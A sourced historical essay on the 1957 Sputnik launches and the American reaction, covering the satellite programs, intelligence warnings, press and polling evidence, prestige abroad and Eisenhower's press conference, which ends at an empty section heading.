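# The Sputnik shock as a precedent for crisis-driven technology racing

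## What was launched, and who was surprised

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Sputnik 1 was a polished aluminum sphere, 58 centimeters across, that held batteries and two radio transmitters. It weighed 83.6 kilograms, circled the Earth about every 96 minutes and beeped on frequencies that amateur radio operators could receive. A month later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which was far heavier and carried a dog. The Sputnik shock was the American political reaction to these two launches. Within a year of Sputnik 1, the United States had created a military research agency and a civilian space agency, passed a law to pay for science education and expanded its missile program.

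Much of the alarm was about the rocket that launched Sputnik 1. It was a modified intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a type of rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents, and the United States did not yet have a working one. Political scientists would call the launch a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that moves an issue to the top of the political agenda. They would call some of the ways politicians then used it securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures outside normal politics seem justified.

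Most of the dates below come from Portree's *NASA's Origins and the Dawn of the Space Age* (1998). The Vanguard 1 date comes from The Space Review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July 1955 | The White House announces plans for an American satellite |
| 2 August 1955 | A Soviet scientist announces plans for a Soviet one |
| 21 August 1957 | The Soviet R-7 missile makes its first successful flight |
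| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1 |
| 3 November 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 2, with the dog Laika and a payload of 508 kilograms |
| 6 December 1957 | The American Vanguard rocket rises about a yard, falls back and explodes |
| 31 January 1958 | The US Army launches Explorer 1, the first American satellite |
| 7 February 1958 | The Defense Department gains the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) |
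| 17 March 1958 | The US Navy's project launches Vanguard 1 |
| 29 July 1958 | President Dwight Eisenhower signs the law creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) |
| 2 September 1958 | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act |
| 1 October 1958 | NASA opens |

### Two announced satellites and one missile

Both countries had promised their satellites to the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a joint research program on the Earth and its surroundings involving nearly 70 countries. It ran from July 1957 to December 1958, a period of intense solar activity. At a planning meeting in Rome on 4 October 1954, exactly three years before Sputnik's launch, scientists adopted an American-sponsored resolution calling for satellites during the IGY. The Soviet delegates were silent, according to Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*,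 a history based on declassified Soviet records.

Four days after the American announcement of July 1955, Leonid Sedov, who chaired a Soviet commission on spaceflight, called about 50 journalists to the Soviet embassy in Copenhagen and told them that his country could launch a satellite within two years. This was partly bluff, because no Soviet satellite project had approval yet and Sedov's commission had almost no influence over the people who built rockets.

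Sergei Korolev was the chief designer of Soviet long-range missiles. In May 1954 the government ordered his bureau to build the R-7, the first Soviet ICBM, and six days later he wrote back that the missile would also make a satellite possible. For a year this got him little beyond permission for modest research. The American plan gave him an argument for a satellite and a deadline. On 30 August 1955 he won approval to use an R-7 to launch one, over the objections of an artillery officer who wanted the missile's flight tests finished first. The same day he told a group of scientists that he hoped to start launching before the IGY began.

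The Soviets then began racing, that is, speeding up development mainly because a rival seemed to be ahead or close behind. Korolev's first design, Object D, was an orbiting laboratory of more than a ton. By late 1956 it was behind schedule, and the R-7's engines were too weak to lift it. Korolev also believed a mistaken report that an American missile test that September had been a failed attempt to orbit a satellite. In January 1957 he asked permission to launch a much simpler satellite first.

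According to Siddiqi, Korolev did much the same in the last week before the launch. It was set for 6 October, the day an American delegate to an IGY conference in Washington was due to read a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet." Korolev suspected that the Americans had timed the talk to a secret launch. The local KGB men told him they had not, but he moved Sputnik forward by two days anyway. So the first satellite was small, and flew when it did, in large part because Korolev feared that the Americans would launch first, when they were moving much more slowly than he was.

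Missile failures nearly ruined the plan. The first three R-7 launches, between May and July 1957, all failed. The fourth, on 21 August, flew 6,500 kilometers to the Kamchatka peninsula in the Soviet Far East, and within a week the Soviet news agency announced, unusually, that the country had an ICBM. American newspapers mostly ignored or doubted the claim. The missile flew successfully again on 7 September. To turn it into a launcher for Sputnik, the engineers mainly had to remove the warhead section and a 300-kilogram radio package, fit a new nose and adjust the engines' burn times.

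This is why the satellite's weight mattered to people who knew rockets. At a spaceflight congress in Barcelona, an American military official told the magazine *Aviation Week* that if the satellite weighed 180 pounds, he was scared. Its actual weight was 184 pounds. Reaching orbit shows that a rocket has the power to cross an ocean, but it is much weaker evidence that a warhead would survive reentry or land near its target.

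### Why the United States came second

The US Army very likely could have launched a satellite before the Soviet Union. Its Redstone missile already existed, and its satellite plan promised a launch a year earlier than the plan the government chose. Five days after Sputnik, Eisenhower (1957) conceded in *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts in the Development of an Earth Satellite* that merging the satellite project with military programs could have put an American satellite in orbit "before now." He said this would have harmed both the science and the missile programs.

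A committee of eight under Homer Stewart, an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, had to choose among three plans. It rejected the Air Force's proposal to use the Atlas missile because that might delay the missile's development. The Army's Project Orbiter had a proven booster, but its five-pound satellite would carry hardly any instruments. The Naval Research Laboratory's Project Vanguard offered fine instruments, but its rocket had mostly not been built. The first stage would be based on the Viking, a research rocket with no use as a weapon.

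Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America's First Satellite Launch* reports that on 3 August 1955 three members voted for Vanguard and two for the Army's Orbiter, while two more, who knew little about missiles, went along with the majority. The eighth member was absent. Portree mentions accounts in which his illness decided the outcome. This is possible, because a vote from him for Orbiter would have tied the count at three, leaving no majority for the other two to join.

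But the committee was working under a policy that favored something like Vanguard. Eisenhower had approved a satellite in May 1955 on condition that it not interfere with the ballistic missile programs. A separate rocket met that condition, made the project look peaceful, and kept military hardware out of view of foreign scientists.

Eisenhower left another reason out of his public statement. The United States wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, and nobody had settled whether a satellite passing over a country violated its sovereignty, as an aircraft would. In February 1955 a panel of scientific advisers on surprise attack proposed that the United States first launch a small scientific satellite to establish the "freedom of space," so that spy satellites could follow. Historians still argue over how much this goal influenced the choice of Vanguard. It was certainly an aim of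 the program, since Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles described it as one six days after Sputnik, at a meeting of the National Security Council (1957), the president's forum for defense and foreign policy.

The Space Review rejects the further theory that Washington let the Soviets go first on purpose so that they would set the precedent, and the record is against it. The May 1955 policy paper noted that the first nation to launch would gain considerable prestige, and the government kept paying for Vanguard as its cost rose from $20 million to $110 million in under two years.

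The government would not pay for a faster launch. When Vanguard's cost overruns reached the National Security Council in May 1957, Eisenhower complained that the scientists had "gold-plated" their instruments. He said the prestige would come from launching a satellite, not from what it carried. He was right, and this was a good argument for using the Army's rocket, but nobody seems to have drawn that conclusion. Eisenhower capped the budget and let Vanguard continue at its own pace.

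### The warnings

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been telling the White House about a Soviet satellite for years. Ryan and Keeley (2017) reviewed the documents in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* and concluded that there was no intelligence failure. They were writing for the CIA's own journal, and their conclusion favors the agency, but the documents largely support it.

In December 1955, US officials estimated that the Soviets could have a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they moved the date up to 1957. On 10 May the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed Eisenhower on evidence from the U-2 spy plane of activity at a second Soviet missile site, Tyuratam, from which Sputnik later flew. In July he wrote to Quarles that the Soviets might choose 17 September, the centenary of a Russian rocket pioneer's birth, but he also listed reasons to doubt it. Korolev had in fact been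 aiming for that day but missed it.

Ryan and Keeley distinguish strategic warning, that an event is likely within some period, from tactical warning of when it will happen. Officials in Washington had strategic warning of the launch but never knew the date. As late as 30 September, a CIA report left the impression that no launch was near. According to the agency's own 1958 review, which judged it more harshly than Ryan and Keeley do, analysts had said what the Soviets could do, but "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite."

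The government also had warnings about prestige, meaning a country's standing in foreign opinion, which both sides treated as a stake in the Cold War. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to the president, called the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose." CIA officials made the same case before and after him. Eisenhower's statement of 9 October 1957 said the program had never been a race, and he had not run it as one, although people had told him it was.

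How much Congress knew is less clear. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, told a journalist that the CIA had kept senior members completely informed, and Dulles backed him up. Yet when CIA staff checked in January 1958, they found records of eight briefings on Soviet missiles to two committees, with no mention of a satellite in any of them. The safest reading is that a handful of senior members knew and the rest did not. Representative William Minshall of Ohio, who accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch," almost certainly did not know.

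Even people who knew about the satellite in advance were alarmed. Russell, who said he had known, declared after the launch that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon." Ignorance of the satellite can explain only part of the alarm in Congress.

The plans had been public since 1955, and a Soviet magazine had printed the satellite's radio frequencies months before the launch. American Heritage's *The Horror of Sputnik* (2007) quotes a historian who thought the launch astonishing "only for the uninformed," a group that included nearly everyone.

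### The meeting of 8 October

Eisenhower met his defense and science advisers at 8:30 a.m. on Tuesday 8 October, four days after the launch. His staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, wrote a two-page memorandum of the conversation, which stayed secret until 1976. It records Eisenhower asking practical questions about whether the Army's or the Navy's rocket could put up a satellite and whether Sputnik's beeps could be coded reconnaissance.

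Historians most often quote Quarles's remark that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally," by establishing freedom of international space. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. Two days later Quarles reported to the National Security Council that Sputnik had passed over practically every nation on Earth and that none had protested. The Soviet Union had set the precedent that the United States had spent two years and many millions of dollars preparing to set itself.

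The launch still taught the government something. At the same council meeting, Dulles said that it had come as no surprise, but Quarles admitted that Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than American officials had believed. Eisenhower told everyone in the room to stand by the existing satellite program, though on 8 October he had already asked his secretary of defense to have the Army prepare its own rocket as a backup. That order took a month to reach the Army's missile center in Alabama and led to Explorer 1.

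The public's reaction did surprise the administration. According to NASA's introduction to *Draft Statements on the Soviet Satellite* (Dulles, 1957), officials had expected the satellite and given some thought to how people might take it, but the scale of the concern still surprised them. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, Allen's brother, wrote the text the day after the launch.

Soviet leaders had also misjudged the launch's impact. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that when the call came he congratulated the engineers and "calmly went to bed." The next morning *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, carried a dry notice of the launch and gave its main headline to another story. The Soviet leadership began to make the most of the launch only as the commotion in the West grew. On 9 October *Pravda* ran a long account of the satellite, written anonymously by Korolev and his colleagues.

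## Press coverage, public opinion and prestige abroad

Opinion polls fit the common story of the Sputnik shock much less well than the newspapers of October 1957 do. In that story, the satellite terrified the American public, and the public's terror forced politicians to act. The Eisenhower Library, which keeps the president's papers, gives a version of it in an online guide, writing that Americans "reacted with a great deal of fear."

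### The first weeks of coverage

*The New York Times* of 5 October announced Sputnik in three lines of half-inch capitals across the full width of the front page, a format that Harford (1997) notes in *Korolev's Triple Play* the paper rarely used. On the evening of 4 October, the paper's aeronautics reporter had telephoned Harford, then executive secretary of the American Rocket Society, to ask how rocket engineers were taking the news. Dickson recounts in *A Blow to the Nation* that an NBC radio announcer played the beeps that night and told listeners they were hearing "the sound that forevermore separates the old from the new." The *Milwaukee Sentinel*, by contrast, gave the launch a small headline and a short article on page three.

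For *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, Wilkinson read newspapers, magazines and readers' letters from late 1957. He found that in less than 48 hours the press was treating the satellite as evidence of Soviet missile superiority. The *Chicago Daily Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times* both took it as proof that the Soviet Union had an ICBM. Ralph McGill, editor of the *Atlanta Constitution*, judged the American missile program inferior to the Soviet one in his front-page column on 7 October. Another article in his paper cited an unnamed Project Vanguard official, who reasoned that a country able to launch a satellite could also drop ICBMs on the United States.

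American reporters had no way of knowing that the R-7 could not yet deliver a warhead. The rocket had flown far enough, but the containers for its dummy warheads had disintegrated on the way down in both August and September, according to The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered*. The failures even helped Korolev get his satellite launch, because he could test the rocket with a satellite on top while engineers worked on a new container.

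American experts also gave journalists a bad argument about missiles. According to *American Heritage*, which cites a *Life* magazine article called "The Case for Being Panicky," they said that if the United States could not orbit a satellite, it could not land a warhead in the Soviet Union either. But the Vanguard satellite rocket was not a military rocket, so its progress was a poor guide to the progress of American missiles.

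The angriest coverage was in the aerospace and defense magazine *Aviation Week*. Its editor, Robert Hotz, wanted a congressional investigation into how the United States had let itself be equaled by a country that less than two decades earlier "couldn't even play in the same scientific ball park." On 21 October the magazine revealed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile launches for two years. Hotz complained that the stations were a secret only to the American people. Critics who had been able to accuse the government of ignorance could now accuse it of knowing about the Soviet missiles and doing too little. The magazine also claimed that the Soviets had possessed ICBM technology since at least 1956, the year before an R-7 first flew.

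Wilkinson also found much evidence that does not fit a story of panic. Newspapers that printed near-hysterical coverage also printed articles praising the Soviet Union. Some readers wrote in to defend Eisenhower or scold commentators for treating him unfairly.

Readers who were frightened by Sputnik disagreed about what to do. Sylvan Gotshal told *The New York Times* that Sputnik was more dangerous for the country's future than Pearl Harbor had been, and wanted satellites and missiles built urgently. Allen Klein told *The Washington Post* that he worried about spy satellites and chemical weapons in orbit, and wanted more effort on disarmament. Michael Caroe asked for strict international control of space. Alfred Machado of New Bedford, Massachusetts, warned *Aviation Week* that Soviet satellites might beam down rays that would leave American bombs "no more explosive than lumps of iron," and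 other readers wrote to correct his physics.

Some people enjoyed Sputnik. Paul Dickson, who described the NBC broadcast, was a college student at the time. In PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America*, he recalls standing on a football field about a week after the launch, watching a light cross the evening sky, and feeling "electrified, delirious."

Sputnik also competed with other news for public attention. The big domestic story on 4 October was Eisenhower's decision to send troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation. When people heard about the satellite, some went outside to look for it and others stayed in to watch the first episode of the comedy *Leave It to Beaver*, according to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*.

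Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, says in Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* (2017) that when Eisenhower met the press the week after the launch, reporters asked a couple of questions about Sputnik and then moved on to Little Rock. He probably understates their interest. The Eisenhower Library lists nine pages of that press conference's transcript under the American satellite program, more than a couple of questions would be likely to fill.

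### What the polls found

Letters show the range of opinion but not how many people held each view. The best source for that is a talk that Donald Michael, a social psychologist and physicist, gave in Washington in October 1958. He had worked on attitude studies for the National Science Foundation, and he collected the results of several polls. A summary survives in *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), from the International Affairs Seminars of Washington. The summary gives few dates or sample sizes and rarely the exact wording of a question.

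| Pollster | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey Research Center | American public, six months before Sputnik 1 | Half had never heard of an earth satellite |
| Sidney Hollander Associates | Baltimore | 60% had heard of satellites and about 17% had a realistic idea of what they were, with little change after the launch |
| Sidney Hollander Associates | Baltimore, after the launch | Asked how the Russians had done it, 54% did not know, 25% said they try harder and 10% said they are just better at that kind of thing |
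| Gallup | Not given, after the launch | 30% credited harder work, 20% German scientists and 15% better organization; a quarter had no explanation |
| Gallup | Not given, after the launch | About half were surprised by the satellite |
| Gallup | Washington and Chicago | 50% saw a blow to American prestige; 60% expected the United States to make the next great scientific advance |
| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* | Minnesota | 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one |
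| Opinion Research Corporation | Not given | 13% said the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, and 46% that it was at least level with Russia |

Americans do not appear to have panicked over Sputnik. Only about one person in eight told the Opinion Research Corporation that the country was dangerously behind. An Associated Press reporter who asked around in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, typically got a grin and a joke. The astronomer Allen Hynek, who also asked around, thought Americans felt that they had lost the ball on their own 40-yard line but would still win the game. But Samuel Lubell, who interviewed people in New Jersey, thought they were hiding misgivings behind a show of unconcern and wanted the country to do something to catch up.

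But Michael leaned toward the calmer reading. He reported that "only" 50 percent of Gallup's sample in Washington and Chicago saw a blow to prestige, though half is a large share. In the Opinion Research Corporation's poll, the 13 percent and the 36 percent together make 49 percent who thought the United States was behind the Soviet Union, slightly more than thought it was not. Before Sputnik, most people had taken the American lead for granted. The polls show that most of the public had noticed the bad news and expected to recover from it.

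Some of that confidence was mistaken. Nearly two-thirds of the Minnesotans, including 56 percent of those with a college education, expected that the country could match the Soviet launch within a month, but it took almost four. People also knew very little about satellites, and the many popular articles published after the launch barely changed this. Many of those who told Gallup that they were not surprised had known nothing about the satellite beforehand, so a few of them may have been hiding their surprise. Two months after the first launch, an estimated 4 percent of Americans had seen either Sputnik.

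### Washington and the issue-makers

Michael divided Americans into three groups: policy-makers in Washington, the general public, and what he called issue-makers, the journalists and other public authorities who told Washington what the public felt. He argued that both policy-makers and issue-makers assumed the public was far more aroused than it was. According to the summary of his talk, if there was any trauma, it "occurred in Washington and not among the general public." Washington judged the public's interest by the amount of newspaper coverage and the language of commentators, and its own words and actions then added to the confusion.

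He also said that many in both elite groups used the occasion for "personal axe-grinding," and that only some appraised the situation calmly. Administration and military leaders contradicted each other. Commentators and ordinary citizens appealed to old virtues and urged the country to live more frugally and work harder, though few knew enough about missiles to explain what the work should be.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Made-in-U.S.S.R. 'Moon' Circles Earth; Space Era Advent Jolts Washington* described officials' alarm at how fast the Soviets had turned research into hardware. Congress was out of town at the time. *Aviation Week* reported that Percival Brundage, Eisenhower's budget director, predicted everyone would forget Sputnik within six months. Perle Mesta, a former American envoy to Luxembourg, replied that in six months they might all be dead. Representative James Patterson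 of Connecticut told a veterans' group that a future "Sputnik V" would weigh more than a ton, jam American radar, radio and television, and broadcast Soviet propaganda anywhere in the world.

Raymond Bauer, a Harvard social psychologist who spoke at the same seminar, had studied an earlier case that suggests how politicians could misjudge the public so badly. When Congress debated the Reciprocal Trade Act in 1953–55, polls showed a majority for the act, but 90 percent of the mail Congress received on the subject favored protection. A congressman who relied on his mail would have misjudged public opinion, and letters to the editor about Sputnik have the same weakness. But poll results also depend on the questions asked. The majority for the trade act disappeared when pollsters asked people whether they would support it even if it hurt American firms. Michael's polls might have produced different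 results if more of them had asked about nuclear attack and fewer about satellites.

Michael's account explains well why politicians believed that voters were demanding action, but it explains less well why people who understood missiles were worried. Russell and Quarles, for instance, did not rely on newspapers to know how far Soviet rocketry had come.

### Did concern grow later?

Launius agrees with Michael that people did not panic in October, but he thinks the mood changed over the next two months. He compares the change to three strikes in baseball. The first, Sputnik 1, excited the nation but did not frighten it. The second was Sputnik 2, and the third was the Vanguard explosion, which Americans saw on live television. By then, he says, it looked as if the Soviets "could do nothing wrong, and the Americans could do nothing right," and people were justifiably concerned.

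Minnesotans who had expected an American satellite within 30 days saw the deadline pass and the rocket blow up. American Heritage cites a later Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed that the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets.

That poll, though, is weaker evidence of a rise than it looks. The Opinion Research Corporation had already found that 49 percent thought the country was behind. The two pollsters asked different questions, one about missiles and the other about the countries' general standing, so the difference between their figures doesn't show how much opinion changed. To measure that, a pollster would have had to ask similar samples the same question in October and again in December or January. The Baltimore survey did compare results from before and after Sputnik 1, but only on what people knew about satellites, which hardly changed.

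There is also evidence against a late panic. TIME correspondents in 33 cities asked about the national mood late in 1957 and described it as "far from panic." People seemed ready to get to work. One Chicago lawyer said that Sputnik, the Middle East and other events had "punctured the psychological Maginot line," presumably meaning a false sense of security. TIME's report is more believable because the magazine was one of Michael's issue-makers and had a commercial reason to find the country frightened.

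Public concern probably grew after Sputnik 2 and the Vanguard failure, and by early 1958 belief in Soviet missile superiority was common. It is hard to tell how much of this was new, or to separate it from the claims about Soviet missiles that officials, generals and senators were making by then. Those claims developed into the missile gap, a Soviet lead in ICBMs that many Americans believed in but that did not exist.

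### Prestige abroad

Foreign newspapers treated the launch as an enormous event. A *Manchester Guardian* editorial on 7 October, "Next Stop Mars?", predicted photographs of the far side of the Moon, which a Soviet probe took two years later. It also concluded that the Soviets had "established a great lead in missile technology," which Harford calls one of the earliest inaccurate predictions of a missile gap. In Paris, *Le Figaro* wrote of the Americans' bitter reflections and said they had little experience of technical humiliation.

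The U.S. Information Agency, which handled the government's publicity abroad, made an informal assessment of world opinion on 17 October 1957. By Portree's summary, it came to four conclusions:

- Many people accepted Soviet claims to scientific and technological superiority.
- America's allies were concerned that the military balance was shifting.
- Soviet propaganda had become much more credible.
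- American prestige had taken a severe blow.

The agency added that near-hysteria in the United States was making friendly countries more worried. If Michael was right, that hysteria was mainly among politicians and the press, but foreigners heard from them and not from ordinary Americans. A European newspaper reader in October 1957 knew what senators and *The New York Times* thought of Sputnik. Allies that depended on the United States for their defense had good reason to worry when American leaders announced that their country had fallen behind, so the alarm in Washington caused some of the loss of prestige that those leaders were complaining about.

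Early polls support the agency's picture. Gallup found that American prestige had fallen in six of the seven foreign cities it surveyed, according to The Globalist. Within weeks, enthusiasm for siding with the United States and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) had also declined in Germany and France. The University Daily Kansan's *Sputniks Hurt U.S. Prestige* (1957) reported the views of 14 foreign students, faculty and staff at the University of Kansas. Ten thought American prestige had suffered and three saw no effect. One of those three, a graduate student from Paris, said the French had long thought of the Soviet Union as a great power and that Sputnik merely confirmed it.

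In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union's world position had improved in 1957 while that of the United States had suffered setbacks. They considered the trend significant but not necessarily lasting. They attributed the closer scrutiny of American power and guarantees to Soviet scientific achievements and the "widely publicized initial US failures" with satellites.

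By July 1959 the United States had launched several satellites and could assess how much prestige it had regained. The U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) gives judgments by region, without percentages. According to the report, interest had fallen since 1957 and coverage had become more sober. Most people now saw the space race as roughly even and expected the lead to change hands. American launches had restored confidence in the country's general scientific leadership, but few foreigners still held the general pre-Sputnik belief that the Soviet Union was a long way from challenging the United States in science, technology and productive power.

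Opinion varied a good deal from place to place:

| Region or country | The agency's reading in July 1959 |
|---|---|
| Western Europe | The United States was ahead in science and technology generally, the Soviet Union in space |
| Latin America | The two were about equal in space, and the United States had regained much if not all of its lost prestige |
| Japan | The two were increasingly even, with American satellites better and Soviet ones more numerous or larger |
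| India | The Soviet Union was now the world's scientific leader |
| Africa | The two were probably about equal, a large change from earlier views of Soviet society |
| Turkey | The United States had been caught napping but had overtaken the Soviet Union |

The agency did not entirely trust the Turkish result. It suspected that strongly pro-American audiences were reassuring themselves, and most students surveyed at Ankara University thought the Soviets were ahead in space. Western Europeans widely blamed the Soviet lead on Washington's refusal to start a crash program, a government effort that accepts higher cost or risk to reach a technical goal sooner. They wanted more urgency from Washington because their security depended on American military strength.

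People everywhere tended to equate success in space with military power. Prestige mattered so much to officials partly because it affected whether allies trusted American protection. In Southeast Asia, the agency found growing unease that a superpower war would draw the region in, and Soviet propagandists worked hard to encourage this fear among allies that hosted American bases.

### How Moscow learned what it had

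The Soviet government had not planned a propaganda triumph. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the launch on 26 September, the satellite was one of many items on the agenda. The Space Review finds no sign that anyone present gave it much thought.

On 5 October, *Pravda* gave its headline to a call for the country to prepare for winter rather than to the satellite (von Twickel 2017). Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei, who was with him in Kiev on the night of the launch, recalls in *We Shocked the World* that the launch got as much space as the defense minister's visit to Yugoslavia, and a worse position. He thinks this was because Soviet citizens already believed they were overtaking the Americans step by step. They had the world's first nuclear power plant and record-breaking jets, so a satellite made them proud but didn't astonish them.

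The notice's tone may be dry simply because the text was written before the satellite flew. Siddiqi found that the head of the commission in charge of the launch wrote it himself on 23 September, eleven days before the launch.

The next day's *Pravda* was almost entirely about the satellite. Its lead column came from New York and quoted congratulations from Joseph Kaplan, who chaired the American committee for the International Geophysical Year. The paper also printed a timetable for seeing the carrier rocket pass overhead, which listed Detroit and Washington among the Soviet cities. In the following days it filled its pages with foreign praise, including a long report from New York, under the headline "Russians Won the Competition." One dispatch from the city claimed that certain American senators were "showing signs of hysteria." On 10 October Allen Dulles told the National Security Council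 that Khrushchev had moved all his propaganda guns into place.

Khrushchev also used the satellite to make threats. He told James Reston of *The New York Times* that a "rocket war" would destroy the United States. Wilkinson argues that Americans might have dismissed this as bluster if their own officers had not lent it support. A US Navy captain confirmed to reporters that Soviet missiles threatened every American and allied base in Western Europe. He also described the countermeasures, but some newspapers left that part out.

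Khrushchev then asked for another launch. Georgy Grechko, an engineer who later became a cosmonaut, told Harford he had heard the story from Korolev. In this account, Khrushchev called Korolev to the Kremlin, admitted he had never expected him to beat the Americans, and asked for something new in space for the 40th anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, a month away.

RussianSpaceWeb's *Decision to fly a dog on the second artificial satellite* gives other witnesses' differing accounts. In one, Khrushchev made the suggestion at a reception. In another, he telephoned several officials, and Korolev protested that the rush could end in disaster. Sergei Khrushchev denied that his father ever pressed engineers to meet a holiday. He thought his father had only asked whether a launch might brighten the occasion, and that Korolev eagerly took up the suggestion and called back a few days later to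 offer a dog. The accounts disagree about who pushed whom, but in all of them the idea came from Khrushchev after Sputnik 1 had succeeded. The government issued its formal decision on 10 or 12 October.

Sputnik 2 became a crash program. According to Grechko, Korolev told his staff that there would be no special drawings or quality checks, and that everyone should follow his own conscience. Engineers handed their sketches straight to the workers. The satellite flew in time for the anniversary of the October Revolution, and Laika died when her capsule overheated. Three days after the launch, Khrushchev joked in his anniversary speech that the Americans had named their satellite Vanguard, but the Soviet ones were in the vanguard.

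Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007) overstates the influence of the American press when it says the outcry there convinced the Soviets to go ahead with Sputnik 2. The Soviet government had approved two small satellites in February 1957, and Moscow had publicly promised several during the International Geophysical Year. Scientists had been talking about sending up a dog since at least September 1956. The anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution was a separate reason to launch, and Korolev, who wanted to put people in space, needed little encouragement.

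The foreign reaction made launches more valuable to the Soviet leadership. In late August, Korolev had won over a reluctant commission only by threatening to refer the matter to the party leadership, which still barely noticed the satellite in late September. By mid-October, Khrushchev was bypassing the usual chain of command to ask Korolev what other spectaculars he could manage, according to Drew Ex Machina, and detailed studies of Moon probes and crewed satellites were under way. The rocket was the same, but the satellite had since drawn a response from abroad, most loudly from the United States. Without that response, the Soviets would very likely still have launched a second satellite, but probably a smaller one at a later date. Instead, they launched a half-ton satellite carrying a dog within a month, and if Launius is right, this worried Americans more than the first satellite had.

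In December the explosion of the American Vanguard rocket gave the Soviet press new material. *Pravda* reprinted the front page of London's *Daily Herald*, which showed the rocket on its pad next to a picture of the explosion under the headline "Oh, What a Flopnik!", and added the caption "Publicity and Reality." At the National Security Council early that month, one official complained that Vanguard's troubles had made the country "the laughing-stock of the whole Free World." Quarles defended announcing launches in advance as part of the philosophy of a scientific program. The U.S. Information Agency's representative wanted the president to forbid any announcement next time until the satellite was in orbit, much the same rule the Soviet commission had adopted for Sputnik 1.

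## Eisenhower's attempt to calm the country

Eisenhower later wrote that Sputnik had given him two problems, according to Cornell University Press' *Sputnik and the Race for Space*. The more immediate one was to relieve what he called near-hysteria by giving people some perspective. The other was to speed up the missile and satellite programs as much as feasible. He worked on calming the public from October 1957 until he had a mild stroke in late November.

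### The first statements

James Hagerty, the president's press secretary, first told reporters that the American satellite program had never been a race and that its timetable would not change. On 5 October he read a short statement in which Eisenhower called the launch "of great scientific interest." When a reporter asked whether that meant the satellite had no significance for security, Hagerty would only repeat the phrase.

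John Foster Dulles drafted a fuller statement the same day and sent it to Hagerty on 8 October. Dulles wrote that the launch had considerable technical importance but involved no basic discovery, and that the value of a satellite would be "highly problematical" for a long time. He credited the Soviet success to scientific training, to the German rocket work captured at Peenemünde in 1945, and to the power of despotic governments to direct everyone's efforts. The White House never issued the draft, but Eisenhower used most of its arguments on 9 October. He overstated one of them by telling reporters that the Russians had captured "all of the German scientists" at Peenemünde, when the most famous of them, Wernher von Braun, was building missiles for the US Army in Alabama.

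Other officials were openly dismissive. On television on the evening of the launch, Admiral Rawson Bennett, the head of naval research, called Sputnik "a hunk of iron almost anybody could launch." Project Vanguard, the satellite program under him, had not yet launched a satellite. Sherman Adams, the White House chief of staff, said the United States had no interest in "an outer-space basketball game." American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* reports that Vice President Richard Nixon thought Adams's remark wrong in substance and disastrous for public opinion. In a speech in San Francisco, Nixon said the country could make no greater mistake than to brush off Sputnik as a scientific stunt. The public was therefore getting conflicting messages from the administration about whether the satellite mattered.

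### The press conference of 9 October

Eisenhower decided against a televised speech because he thought it would look alarmist, and held a press conference instead. The day before, he told Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, that he wanted to allay alarm without belittling the Soviet achievement. He faced 245 reporters for 33 minutes, in what his biographer Stephen Ambrose considered one of the most hostile press conferences of his presidency. In the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower 1957), only two of the 20 or so questioners asked about Little Rock and two about a possible visit by the Soviet defense minister, while the rest asked about satellites, missiles and outer space.

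Merriman Smith of the United Press asked the first question. He said that Russia had launched a satellite and claimed to have fired an ICBM, while the United States had done neither, and he asked what the president was going to do about it. Eisenhower answered with a history of Vanguard's budget and said that nobody had ever asked for "one nickel" to speed the project up. He left out his best answer, which was that he had asked for the Army's rocket as a backup the day before.

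Hazel Markel of NBC asked Eisenhower whether he was really no more concerned about the nation's security with a Russian satellite overhead. He replied that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota," which became the most quoted line of the day. In the same answer he said that Sputnik proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets, and that this was important. Elsewhere he called it "one small ball in the air," but he admitted that its reported weight had astonished American scientists and that he wished the American missile program were further ahead. A newspaper could make him sound complacent or worried, depending on which sentences it printed.

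Cornell University Press suggests that Eisenhower would have been more convincing if he had led with his lack of concern and never strayed from it, but this is doubtful. The *New York Post* agreed the next day that Sputnik could not hurt anyone, but still complained of poor planning and of a nation better at producing washing machines than satellites. It objected to falling behind, and a calmer president would not have resolved that complaint.

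On missiles, Eisenhower was more accurate than most of his critics. He refused to give an estimate of the Soviet ICBM, but he said nobody could judge its usefulness in war without knowing its accuracy. He also treated the claim of a successful reentry as unproven, and the dummy warheads had broken up on the way down. He was less candid about spying. When May Craig of the *Portland Press Herald* asked about satellites watching other countries, he said that was "a long ways off." The Air Force was already developing a reconnaissance satellite, and Eisenhower had asked about it the day before.

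### Killian and the November addresses

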